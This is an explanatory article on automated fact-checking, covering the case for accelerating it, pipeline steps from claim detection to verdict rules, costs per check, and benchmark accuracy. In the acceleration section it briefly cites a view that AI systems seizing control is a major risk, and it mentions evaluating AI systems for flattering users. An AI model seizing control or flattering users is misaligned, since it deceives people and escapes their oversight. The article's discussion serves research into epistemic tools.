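# Automated fact-checking and the case for accelerating it

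## What is automated fact-checking, and why would anyone speed it up on purpose?

Automated fact-checking uses software, today mostly large language models, to judge whether a statement agrees with the available evidence. It began as a research topic in computational linguistics and borrows its aims from journalism. Some researchers and funders now want to speed up its development. They expect people to need better tools for telling what is true before AI becomes much more powerful, and they doubt that the market will supply them in time.

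In this field, a claim is a statement definite enough that evidence could support or refute it. If a neighbour says the council has doubled parking fines since 2020, that is a claim, because it names a body, a quantity and a period, and councils publish what they charge. "Parking fines are a disgrace" is an opinion, which no document could settle. Angie Holan, as editor of the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, put the question of fact or opinion first in her advice to reporters, according to *8 tips for fact checking from politifact*. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart.

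A claim-checker is a system that takes a claim, gathers evidence and returns a verdict or a short note of context, with little or no human work. For the neighbour's claim, it might find a fine of £50 in the 2020 schedule of charges and £70 in the current one. The verdict is a label, in this case "refuted", because the fine rose by 40% rather than doubling. If the fine had risen to £100, the verdict would be "supported". It would be "not enough information" if the council had published nothing, and "conflicting evidence" if the council's website and printed notices disagreed. A note of context would give the two figures without a label.

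### Why professional fact-checkers reach so few claims

Professional fact-checkers are journalists or organisations that publish checks of public claims using a stated method. Many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, run by the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit. According to Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), the network's code requires members to disclose their methods, funding and ownership, and to document each check well enough for others to replicate it. Much of the work is reading and making phone calls. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a researcher at the Australian outlet RMIT ABC Fact Check contacts experts in the field and occasionally the speaker, while a reporter at PolitiFact proposes one of six ratings, from "Pants on Fire" to "True".

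Few people do this work. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a university research centre, and found that more than thirty had stopped in 2025 while ten had started. Of the 141 organisations that answered Poynter's survey, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time staff and 74.5% had budgets under $500,000. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, writes of "hundreds of thousands of false claims" every day, which is a rough estimate, not a count. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that ClaimReview, the shared format in which many fact-checkers record their verdicts, has yielded a database of over 250,000 claims going back to 2015. If the daily estimate is about right, that decade of recorded checks would cover roughly one day of false claims.

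The gap is easiest to see in politics. Stencel, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, reviewed the output of 50 state and local projects during the 2022 American midterm campaign. The projects published 976 fact-checks, which covered 33 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives and 47 (0.6%) of the 7,386 state legislators. National outlets also checked some politicians in these groups, so the true coverage was higher, though they concentrate on high-profile races and prominent politicians.

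Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check and publish, and this skews their record toward false claims. Full Fact (2025), a British organisation, says its team can review only "a tiny fraction" of each day's output and looks for claims that could do harm. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that fact-checkers do not publish the results of every investigation. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), true verdicts made up 8% of a collection of 118,112 claims from 39 organisations. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and had a share of 73.7%. Systems trained or tested on this record inherit the skew. In the ClaimReview sample of *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, 76.3% of claims were rated false or close to false, so a program that always answered "false" would match the professionals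 on about three claims in four.

In Poynter's survey, 53.3% of fact-checking organisations had integrated AI tools, mainly for research and translation. Only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead in their work within three years.

### Three jobs under one name

People use "automated fact-checking" for at least three different jobs, and the parking fines can serve for all of them.

An opposition politician says in a televised debate that the council has doubled the fines. To judge whether this public statement is true, a claim-checker has to find its own evidence and weigh sources against one another, as professional fact-checkers do.

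Now suppose a residents' association prints the same sentence in a report, with a footnote to a council budget paper. Checking a document against its cited sources means opening that paper and seeing whether it supports the sentence. This doesn't establish whether the sentence is true, since the source may be wrong, or the sentence may be true but have a footnote that doesn't support it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a simple product of this kind, a button that answers the question "does the paper actually say that?" and shows the two passages side by side.

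Last, a motorist asks a chatbot, and the chatbot replies that fines have doubled. Checking an AI system's output can call for either sort of evidence: the documents the system retrieved, or the open web if it answered from memory. The check can also run as a filter before the reader sees the answer. The difficulty is the number of claims, which itself depends on what one counts. *WildClaims* (2025) compared two automatic methods for extracting factual claims from chatbot conversations. One found an average of 10.4 claims per conversation and the other 30.3. By the stricter method, at least 18% of conversations contained a claim worth checking, a deliberately low estimate that assumes no conversation contains more than one.

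An accuracy figure for one of these jobs therefore does not apply to another. A system that compares a sentence with a given paper does not have to search for evidence, but one that checks a politician's statement does, and that search may go wrong.

Researchers have often left unclear what job they want automated fact-checking to do. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) coded the stated purposes of 100 highly cited papers. Most papers, 82 of them, presented the technology as a way to limit misinformation, but 56% were vague about how it would do so or who would use it. The most common omission, in 31% of papers, was what would happen after a system identified misinformation, whether removal, a warning label, or a journalist's attention. Of the papers that aimed to replace human fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification, which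 assigns a label to a text, and only 31% included a search for evidence, although a good fact-check consists mostly of finding and explaining evidence. The study covered only introductions and abstracts, and a list ranked by citations favours older work, so the figures describe the field's first decade better than its present.

Unlike the earlier papers, some later work starts with the people who use fact-checking tools. In a small study, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked the claims in a data-driven article with a set of tools that included an automatic check. They ran that check on 90 of 156 claims but picked it as the most helpful tool for only 22.6% of their verdicts.

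### What acceleration means here

Automated fact-checkers are a kind of epistemic AI tool, meaning one designed to help people find out what is true or reason better. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might come safely through the arrival of very capable AI, lists fact-checking systems alongside forecasting systems and aids to philosophical reflection in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* also describes an event, held jointly with Elicit, where about 40 people built such tools in a day. Deliberate acceleration means funding or building a capability so that it arrives earlier than it otherwise would, relative to riskier capabilities. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) places this within the older idea of differential technological development, which is that people should advance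 protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

The case for accelerating automated fact-checking is mostly about the order in which technologies arrive. Forethought argues that when AI improves quickly, a lead of a few months can decide whether a protective capability exists before the danger it addresses. Outsiders may speed up lucrative products by only weeks or months, but products that few companies have reason to build by perhaps years. Speeding up a technology also requires no agreement from others, whereas slowing a dangerous one usually does. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden adds a reason specific to knowledge. He thinks most of the risk of AI systems seizing control comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who underestimate that risk, and that his own probability of such a takeover would more than halve if people's beliefs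 about it were well calibrated. He also suspects that poor judgement reinforces itself, since people who reason badly are less able to recognise a better method. Forethought acknowledges that the market may soon close any lead a funder gains, that new models may make the work obsolete, and that some applications could hasten AI progress in general. It replies that even a short lead can matter at a critical moment, and that funders can choose tools far from the core of AI research.

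### Five sketches and an argument about honesty

The fullest proposal for claim-checking in this spirit is Forethought's essay of December 2025, which outlines five tools.

- Community notes for everything would extend to the whole internet the system on X in which users write and rate short notes of context on posts, and would show a note only where a large consensus of readers is likely to find it helpful.
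- Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that persuade by misleading, or that misreport the works they cite, while a person reads or writes.
- Reliability tracking would score public figures and organisations on whether their factual statements agreed with primary sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises.
- Epistemic virtue evals would test AI systems in public for traits such as calibration, bias and the habit of flattering the user.
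- Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back through its citations to the original data, with a reliability score for each link.

The costs look affordable for text with many readers. Forethought roughly estimates that a note on one post would cost between one and ten cents. Marking up everything one person reads in an hour could take three million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to price their models), which would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds.

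Readers would benefit directly, but Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from a change in how speakers behave. The essay describes two stable states of a society. Where most people are honest, a lie stands out and someone finds it worthwhile to investigate, so people do best by being honest. Where lying is common, nobody bothers to punish it, so people gain by lying. Corruption works in a similar way. Making claims easy to check could move a society towards the honest state, in which manipulators would find it harder to gather power and the public would find it easier to see which actions risk catastrophe.

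The argument depends on whether fact-checking makes honesty the better choice for a speaker. Suppose a speaker gains g by misleading people and loses c if exposed. Let p be the chance that a misleading statement is flagged, and q the chance that an honest one is flagged by mistake. A misleading speaker can expect g − pc and an honest one −qc, so honesty is the better choice when (p − q)c is greater than g. If g is 10, c is 30, and checks flag 60% of misleading statements and 10% of honest ones, then (p − q)c is 15, which is greater than g. For an American state legislator facing only local fact-checkers in 2022, p was close to zero. Automation could raise p a great deal, but it doesn't by itself change c, and careless automation also raises q.

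Four premises have to hold for the argument to work, and all of them are open to test.

1. The checks are accurate. What counts is the gap between p and q, so a checker that flags liars and honest people alike deters nobody. Forethought expects errors in scoring people's track records but thinks developers could make them small enough for the scores to mean something.
2. People see the checks and trust them. Most people will not go looking for such tools, Forethought concedes, and unreliable sources will have every reason to attack the ratings or set up rival ones. Trust can also settle on the wrong tool. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this trust lock-in, a state in which a widely trusted tool is hard to displace even if it does not deserve the trust, and treats it as the central worry about tools that track misinformation.
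3. People change their minds, about the claim and also about the person who made it. A voter may accept that fines rose by 40% and still think no worse of the politician who said that they had doubled. In that case c hardly moves.
4. Speakers care, and respond by becoming more honest. An anonymous account has little reputation to lose, and Forethought's picture of an honest society makes an exception for anonymous speakers. A politician who does care has other ways out, such as speaking more vaguely or deleting old statements that have aged badly. Forethought would score a vague claim as an average over its plausible readings and keep a record of who deletes what.

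## How does a system get from a claim to a verdict?

Most claim-checkers work as a pipeline, in which each step passes its result to the next. CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, orders the steps much as a newsroom would, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams. The system spots claims worth checking and looks for earlier checks of them. If it finds none, it gathers evidence, chooses a verdict and writes a short explanation. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) instead divides the work into three stages and uses "claim extraction" to mean breaking a complex claim into parts, not finding claims in a text.

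The claim "The founder of Acme was born in France" illustrates the steps. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) constructed it so that no single passage settles it. A checker needs three passages: "Mira founded Acme", "Mira was born in Alder" and "Alder is a city in France".

### Finding the claim, and any earlier check of it

The Acme sentence might appear in a magazine profile of two hundred sentences, many of them opinions or small talk, so a system has to choose which ones to check. ClaimBuster, which researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington began building in the mid-2010s, scored each sentence of an American presidential debate by how much it deserved checking. It learned to do this from sentences that people had labelled by hand. A large language model can now do the same from a written instruction.

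"Worth checking" is harder to define. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VEX-Bench* that researchers have no shared definition, because fact-checking organisations differ in their goals and budgets. Their own scale gives an article points for specific claims, for the harm it could do if believed, and for signs of a credible source. Forgers can meet all of these criteria. In the study, language models produced false articles that cited real institutions and government agencies, the sort that a screening system sends to the front of the queue.

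The next step is matching, in which the system searches a collection of past checks, such as the ClaimReview database, for a claim that means the same thing as the new one. Similar wording isn't enough. "Acme's founder is French" looks close to the Acme claim, but people can be French without having been born in France. Dates matter too, since "fines have doubled" may be false one year and true the next. *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (2025) uses language-model agents, which carry out a task in several steps, to make the comparison.

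Finding an existing fact-check of a claim saves all the later work, but it would spoil a test of the system. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) measured the accuracy of a web-searching checker and excluded every page published after the claim, because the search could otherwise have returned the professional fact-check that supplied the correct answer.

### Splitting compound statements

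The magazine might instead have written, "Mira, the French-born founder of Acme, sold the company in 2019." That sentence makes three claims, and a single verdict would not show which of them is wrong. FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring text written by language models, helped make it common to split text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can each be true or false. It scored a text by the share of its atomic claims that Wikipedia supported. Here the atomic claims are "Mira founded Acme", "Mira was born in France" and "Mira sold Acme in 2019". Each one repeats the name because later steps may process it separately from the others.

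A checker that treats a statement with several parts as one unit tends to call it supported on partial evidence, according to the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). Splitting the statement guards against this mistake but adds errors of its own, and *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, describes the evidence for splitting as mixed. Whether it helps depends on the length of the text and the strength of the checking model, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025).

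The splits can be fairly clean. Researchers read 120 of them for *VetScore* (2026), which deals with answers to veterinary questions, and found problems in 11, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete splits. Correcting these hardly changed the scores.

Combining the verdicts on the pieces can cause more errors. Suppose a system calls a statement supported only if every piece is supported, and it recognises a true piece 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will recognise a true statement with five pieces only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. *DecMetrics* (2025) used this all-or-nothing rule and reported slightly worse performance than without splitting, which it attributed to inessential pieces that were hard to verify.

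Splitting a claim into separate statements can also lose meaning that depends on the connection between them. "The council raised parking fines after its leader bought a car park" splits into two statements that may both be true, but neither contains the accusation implied by the original.

Splitting doesn't help much with the Acme claim, for another reason. Its parts would be "someone founded Acme" and "that person was born in France", and the system has to find out who founded Acme before it can check the second.

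### Keywords, meanings and how to combine them

The retrieval step searches a collection or the web for passages bearing on the claim. The older method is keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Rare words count for more, and the formula corrects for length so that long passages have no built-in advantage. Pavlíček and colleagues drop common words from the claim and accept any passage that contains at least one of the rest. For the Acme claim, that leaves "founder", "Acme", "born" and "France". "Mira founded Acme" ranks high because few passages contain the word "Acme". "Alder is a city in France" matches only on "France", so it is harder to pick out from the other passages that mention the country.

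Search by meaning, also called dense retrieval, uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers (768 in the system of Pavlíček and colleagues), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system treats each list as an arrow in space and ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between the passage's arrow and the claim's, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. It can find "Mira started the firm in her garage", which shares no keyword with the claim. It is less reliable with names, and may rank a passage about the French-born founder of another company above one about Acme.

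Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because a BM25 score has no upper limit and a cosine never exceeds 1. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

score of a passage = sum, over the lists that contain it, of 1 / (60 + rank)

Pavlíček and colleagues count ranks from zero, so the first passage in a list has rank 0 and the second has rank 1. A passage that comes second in both lists scores 1/61 + 1/61 = 0.0328. One that comes first in one list and fifth in the other scores 1/60 + 1/64 = 0.0323, so it ranks just below the other passage. Most systems count from one, which lowers every score a little but doesn't change the order of these two passages.

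The number 60 makes score differences near the top of a list small, so a passage gains more by appearing in both lists than by leading one of them. If each list holds 40 passages, one that comes last in both scores 1/99 + 1/99 = 0.0202, while one that comes first in one list and is absent from the other scores 1/60 = 0.0167. This is usually sensible, but it puts a passage like "Alder is a city in France" at a disadvantage if only the keyword search finds it.

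A second model, called a reranker, then reads the claim together with each passage and reorders the candidates. This is slow, so the system does it for only a few dozen passages.

Checkers that use the open web can leave most of the search for evidence to a search engine. Putta and colleagues have a small language model write queries for Google, and their public demonstration uses only the top three results.

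### One search, a list of questions or an agent

A system can stop after one search or search again. SAFE, a checker that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, sent several Google queries for each atomic claim and wrote each new query after reading the earlier results. In 2025 and 2026, researchers were comparing ways to decide when to search again, and the Acme claim illustrates how they differ.

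A single search with the claim as the query will probably find "Mira founded Acme". The other two passages share only "born" and "France" with the claim. A search of a few dozen passages would return them anyway, but Pavlíček and colleagues also searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, where a great many others could rank above them. If the search returns only the first passage, the judge should answer "not enough information", even though the collection contains the missing evidence.

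With a question list, the model plans before it searches. It might write "Who founded Acme?", "Where was the founder of Acme born?" and "Is that place in France?", and search for each. It then marks which questions the passages have answered and writes one more query for each open question. The system has now read that Mira founded Acme, so it can search for where Mira was born and find Alder. But if it sends the follow-up query for the third question in the same round, it has not yet read about Alder and cannot include the town's name.

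Pavlíček and colleagues built another version that inserts each answer into the next question. The system searches for "Where was Mira born?" only after a program confirms that the quotation behind "Mira" appears in a source. This method suits the Acme claim, but if one step fails, the later steps fail too, and this happened often with the small model they used.

A tool-using agent picks each action after seeing the result of the last. For the Acme claim it might proceed like this:

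1. search by keyword for "Acme founder"
2. read the passage about Mira
3. search for Mira's birthplace
4. read the passage about Alder
5. search for "Alder city"
6. read the passage that places Alder in France
7. finish, and pass the three passages on

That takes seven of the twelve allowed model calls before the claim is judged. The agent can handle a chain of steps whose length isn't known in advance. But it can also mistake another Mira for the right one and look up the wrong town, and some agents in the study got stuck repeating an earlier action.

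A compromise that takes less computation is to search once, then have the model check whether the passages are enough and search again if they aren't. If the model has read about Mira and Alder, it can search for the country Alder is in. ClaimCheck works roughly like this. Its model summarises each web page in at most five sentences, discards useless pages, writes an analysis and requests another search only if the analysis shows a serious gap.

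On the large collections, a single search took about one model call per claim, the question list took about 4.6, and the agent took between 7.7 and 10.9. Neither the question list nor the agent was clearly more accurate than the single search. One model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, made all the search decisions in that study, so a stronger model might get more from the extra steps.

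### What the judge gets to read

The judge is the model that reads the claim and the retrieved passages and chooses the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues give it at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. Today's models accept far more, but extra text can make them less accurate. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, placed the right evidence at different points in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Across five open models, accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. Accuracy also tended to fall as the prompt grew from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, even though the evidence was always there. Real search results are probably more distracting than this unrelated text because they concern the same subject as the claim.

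With so few places, duplicates are a waste. Ten newspapers may have printed the same press release, and a search by meaning will rank all ten near the top. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, take the 20 passages closest to the claim and cut them to seven with a method called maximal marginal relevance. It fills the places one at a time, and gives each remaining passage this score:

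0.8 × (similarity to the claim) − 0.2 × (similarity to the closest passage already chosen)

Suppose one passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the claim and 0.95 to a passage already on the list. It scores 0.64 − 0.19 = 0.45. Another passage has a similarity of 0.70 to the claim and at most 0.30 to anything on the list, so it scores higher, at 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50.

Selection can also discard useful passages that the search found. A reranker compares each passage with the original claim, so it may drop "Alder is a city in France", which mentions neither Acme nor its founder, in favor of a passage about Acme's Paris office. The system of Pavlíček and colleagues repeats the selection with each new batch of passages, so a later passage can displace an earlier one that the argument needed. Their chained version protects against this by keeping the passages of a completed chain together.

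### The verdict, and the rules that can overturn it

If the earlier steps worked, the judge now has the three passages. Ullrich and Drchal use a single model call to write up to ten questions, answer them from the numbered sources, rate each of the four possible verdicts from 1 to 5 and name the most likely one.

The verdict can depend heavily on how the judge is instructed. ClaimCheck's judge is instructed to label a claim "refuted" if no credible source supports it, and to use "not enough evidence" only as a last resort. The system of Pavlíček and colleagues returns "not enough information" whenever it can't cite a passage that justifies its verdict. Suppose the search has found that Mira founded Acme but nothing about her birth. ClaimCheck would lean towards "refuted", and the other system towards "not enough information". Two checkers could therefore reach different verdicts from the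 same passages, even if they reason equally well.

Some systems spend more computation on the judgement itself. A simple method is to ask the same model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and take the majority verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared this with a kind of hearing. One model call proposes quotations for or against the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence. Ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing which side it was meant to support, and code works out the verdict from the quotations that remain. If none remain, the hearing ends without a verdict.

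Finally, many systems check the judge's reply before anyone sees it. In the retrieval study, the judge reports its verdict, its reading of each passage, its confidence in each reading and how much of the claim the evidence covers. The system then applies four rules to this reply.

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge itself read the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
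- A verdict of "supported" also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- If the judge read some passages as supporting the claim and others as refuting it, the verdict has to be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim reports what someone said or announced, a second model call checks that the passages establish who said it, what they said and when.

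A verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information". The first rule could cancel a correct verdict on the Acme claim, even after a perfect search. None of the three passages supports the claim alone, so a careful judge may mark each as partial support and correctly answer "supported". The rule then cancels that verdict because no passage is marked as full support. This happened to two claims in the study that needed two passages each.

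The fourth rule has a cruder weakness, because a list of verbs triggers it. In the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", it mistook "states" for a verb meaning "says". On real-world claims, the rules cancelled more correct verdicts than they produced. Pavlíček and colleagues would still keep such checks, because a verdict that no passage supports is of little use to a reader, but they suggest repairing some contradictions instead of cancelling the verdict. For example, when the judge's verdict disagrees with its own reading of every passage, the system could take the verdict from those readings.

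The last step is to write an explanation. In 2026, CheckThat! added a task in which a system writes a whole fact-checking article from a claim, a verdict and a set of sources. The DS@GT team gave a small model the human fact-checker's verdict at the start so that the article would lead to that conclusion. Such an article can be useful to a reader, but its fluency is no evidence that the verdict is right, since the model would have written an article supporting the opposite verdict just as readily.

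### What a check costs

Forethought's estimate of one to ten cents per post assumes 1,000 tokens of model output, which it called a very rough guess. Its estimate of 3 million tokens for an hour of reading assumes 30 pages, 20 sentences per page, 5 model calls per sentence, and 1,000 tokens per call.

Those figures date from December 2025. At that time OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, already an older model, according to *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026). *PremiseCheck* (2026) lists prices for two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Huang and colleagues give the prices for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table applies all four models' prices to Forethought's assumptions. The lower figure for an hour of reading counts every token as input,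 and the higher one counts every token as output.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One post | One hour of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (December 2025) | $2.50 | $10.00 | 1.0 cent | $7.50 to $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | $3.00 | $15.00 | 1.5 cents | $9 to $45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | $0.75 | $4.50 | 0.5 cents | $2.25 to $13.50 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | $5.00 | $30.00 | 3.0 cents | $15 to $90 |

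The larger model costs two to three times as much per token as GPT-4o did, and the smaller one costs less than half as much. Small models may be good enough for much of this work. ClaimCheck did about as well with a 4-billion-parameter model as with one eight times the size, and its developers put the cost at about $1 per hundred claims. OpenAI also charges only a tenth of the normal input price for text that a program has sent recently, which would lower costs for a system that sends the same page with every sentence it checks.

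Forethought's figure for a post leaves out the evidence, which the model also has to read. For each claim, Ullrich and Drchal sent GPT-5.1 about 11,000 tokens and got 1,150 back, at an average cost of 1.3 cents through a discounted service for non-urgent work. At GPT-5.5's list price, the same check would cost about nine cents, just within Forethought's range. More than half of that would be for input.

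Web searches and downloads cost extra. In tests by Huang and colleagues, having an agent check one article could cost more than 20 cents, about two-thirds of it for web searches. For claims that come with pictures, Ullrich and Drchal calculate that downloading pages through a paid service could add up to five cents per image, several times what they paid for the model. They recommend free software instead.

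Longer procedures make more model calls, but their cost rises more slowly than the number of calls. *GANDR* (2026) describes a legal system that checks each atomic claim separately. It made 10 to 13 calls per answer instead of one and cost about three times as much. Some checks hardly need a language model. For checking whether a cited work exists as described, *HALLMARK* (2026) puts the cost of rule-based tools at a fraction of a cent per reference and that of a single model call at a few cents. Agents cost two to five times more than the single call, without a matching gain in accuracy.

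Speed is more of a limit than cost. Even an hour of annotation at $90 comes to less than a cent per reader when ten thousand people read the result. ClaimCheck took 79 seconds per claim on a consumer graphics card, which is fast enough to add a note to a post that is starting to spread but too slow to reach someone who is scrolling past it.

Cost also matters because a false article is cheaper to produce than to check. Huang and colleagues found that an agent's check cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating the false article with a language model. A checker that investigates every article from scratch would therefore need a larger budget than the forgers. Copies and rewordings are cheaper to check, because the matching step can reuse one investigation for all of them.

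## How accurate are the systems, and where do they go wrong?

A claim-checker's accuracy depends heavily on the test. One of the best systems of 2025 gave the right verdict on 70% of the claims in one collection and on 37% in another. In 2026, researchers ran several systems on the same claims and traced wrong verdicts back through each step of the process. The largest losses in accuracy came from failed searches for evidence, but the component that gives the verdict still made many errors when it had the right evidence.

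### Two tests and how to read their scores

FEVER, a test published in 2018, set the pattern for most later ones. Its claims derive from Wikipedia, and human annotators marked the sentences that support or refute them. A system has to find those sentences among 5.4 million Wikipedia pages and then label the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The last label means only that Wikipedia doesn't settle the matter, so the claim may well be true. FEVER 2.0, a follow-up from 2019, added claims that people wrote to mislead the systems.

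AVeriTeC, from 2023, uses real claims that fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Annotators turned each investigation into questions and answers with web sources, then chose one of four verdicts, the last covering both conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. Teams competed on AVeriTeC in 2024 and 2025. According to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 rules allowed only models with published weights and limited systems to 23 gigabytes of graphics memory, one minute per claim and a fixed collection of documents. Systems without those limits can do better than the winners did.

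The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the answer key. It overstates a system's ability when most claims have the same verdict. In their study of where errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues drew 100 AVeriTeC claims. The answer key marks 66 of them as refuted, 21 as supported, 7 as "not enough information" and 6 as conflicting, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66%.

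Macro-F1 exposes such a program. For each verdict, precision P is the share of the program's uses of that verdict that are right, and recall R is the share of the claims deserving that verdict that received it. The two combine into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict. A program that always answers "refuted" has a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1 for that verdict, so its F1 there is 0.80. Its F1 for each of the other three verdicts is zero, so its macro-F1 is 0.20.

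The AVeriTeC competition also has its own score, which credits a verdict only if the system found evidence close enough to the annotators'. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. When Usmanova and colleagues tested the two leading systems of 2025, the winner (an earlier system by Ullrich and Drchal) scored 0.54 on this score and the runner-up, SANCTUARY, got 0.22, but SANCTUARY had the higher plain accuracy, 71% to 61%.

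Small differences between systems mean little, because answer keys contain mistakes and models can give different verdicts on the same claim. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models examine 40 wrong verdicts, and the models attributed 38% of them to a mistaken or debatable label. That figure is rough, since the two models agreed on only 72% of the cases. Pavlíček and colleagues sent their judge the same requests twice, with settings meant to make its replies repeatable, and the verdict changed on 20 of 293 claims. Both groups disregard gaps of less than about four or five points.

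### The same systems on four collections

Usmanova and colleagues compared nine systems, ranging from random guessing to the two competition leaders. They tested them on AVeriTeC, SciFact (1,409 biomedical claims written by experts), ClimateCheck (3,199 climate claims from social media) and ClimateFEVER (7,675 climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia). The table gives the macro-F1 of six of the nine systems.

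| System | Sees evidence? | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Word-frequency classifier | no | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer, trained on labelled claims | no | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with keyword search | yes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| SANCTUARY | yes | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
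| Ullrich and Drchal's 2025 system | yes | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

SANCTUARY had the best score on SciFact, 0.70, but scored 0.31 on ClimateCheck, slightly below random guessing. The best score on ClimateCheck, 0.61, came from Longformer, an older and much smaller model that was given only the claim and no evidence.

Longformer succeeded on ClimateCheck only because the wording of a claim often reveals its label. It learned how false claims in one collection tend to be worded, and it would fail as soon as people phrased them differently. A good score on ClimateCheck is therefore weak evidence that a system can check facts.

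The systems that searched for evidence had trouble because social media posts and scientific abstracts use different words. For a post that the researchers paraphrase as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", the search returned an unrelated document about sea-surface temperature. The system answered "not enough information", although the answer key marks the claim as supported. On average, the words that a ClimateCheck claim shared with its reference evidence made up 4.7% of all the different words in the two texts, compared with 12.2% for ClimateFEVER. Irony also caused trouble. Annotators labeled the post "Scientists proved global warming is fake news" as "refuted" because they took it literally, although it was mocking climate denial.

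Poor evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence. With the same prompt, two Llama models lost 24 and 19 points of accuracy on ClimateCheck when they received search results as well as the claim. On AVeriTeC, where claims and web pages share more vocabulary, the search results raised their accuracy by 22 and 7 points.

To measure how much poor search lowers accuracy, Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with the reference evidence. The accuracy of the two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model and collection. The researchers conclude that search is the main bottleneck and that improving it would help more than a better judge would. Their experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it covers only two models, both dated. On ClimateCheck, the gain would also leave the models at roughly 42% and 50%, below the 53%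 and 54% they reached from the claim alone, so they evidently had difficulty judging good evidence as well.

### Complete evidence, wrong verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues studied that difficulty using 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC and one model with 9 billion parameters. In the first condition, the system searched very small text stores containing little except the reference evidence. All 100 FEVER claims shared a store of 46 passages, for example, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten annotated answers. Almost any search succeeds in a store that small. A single search brought the complete reference evidence to the judge for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

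Even so, the system was right on only 81% of the FEVER claims, 74% of the FEVER 2.0 claims and 65% of the AVeriTeC claims. Its most common error, made 34 times, was to answer "not enough information" about a claim that the answer key marks as supported or refuted. In 33 of those cases, the judge had the complete evidence.

One of the 33 was a claim that Labor Day is "incapable of" honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search found the Wikipedia sentence saying that the holiday honours these contributions. The judge marked the passage as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but entered "supported" as its verdict. One of the rules described earlier then changed the answer to "not enough information", because the judge had marked no passage as supporting the claim. Someone who looked only at the final answer would probably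 have blamed the search, even though it had found the right sentence.

In five of the 33 cases, the judge, a small model, gave a verdict that contradicted its own reading of the passages, and each time the reading pointed to the right verdict. Other models make the same mistake. When ten judges from eight model families read identical evidence, eight of them sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own reading of every passage.

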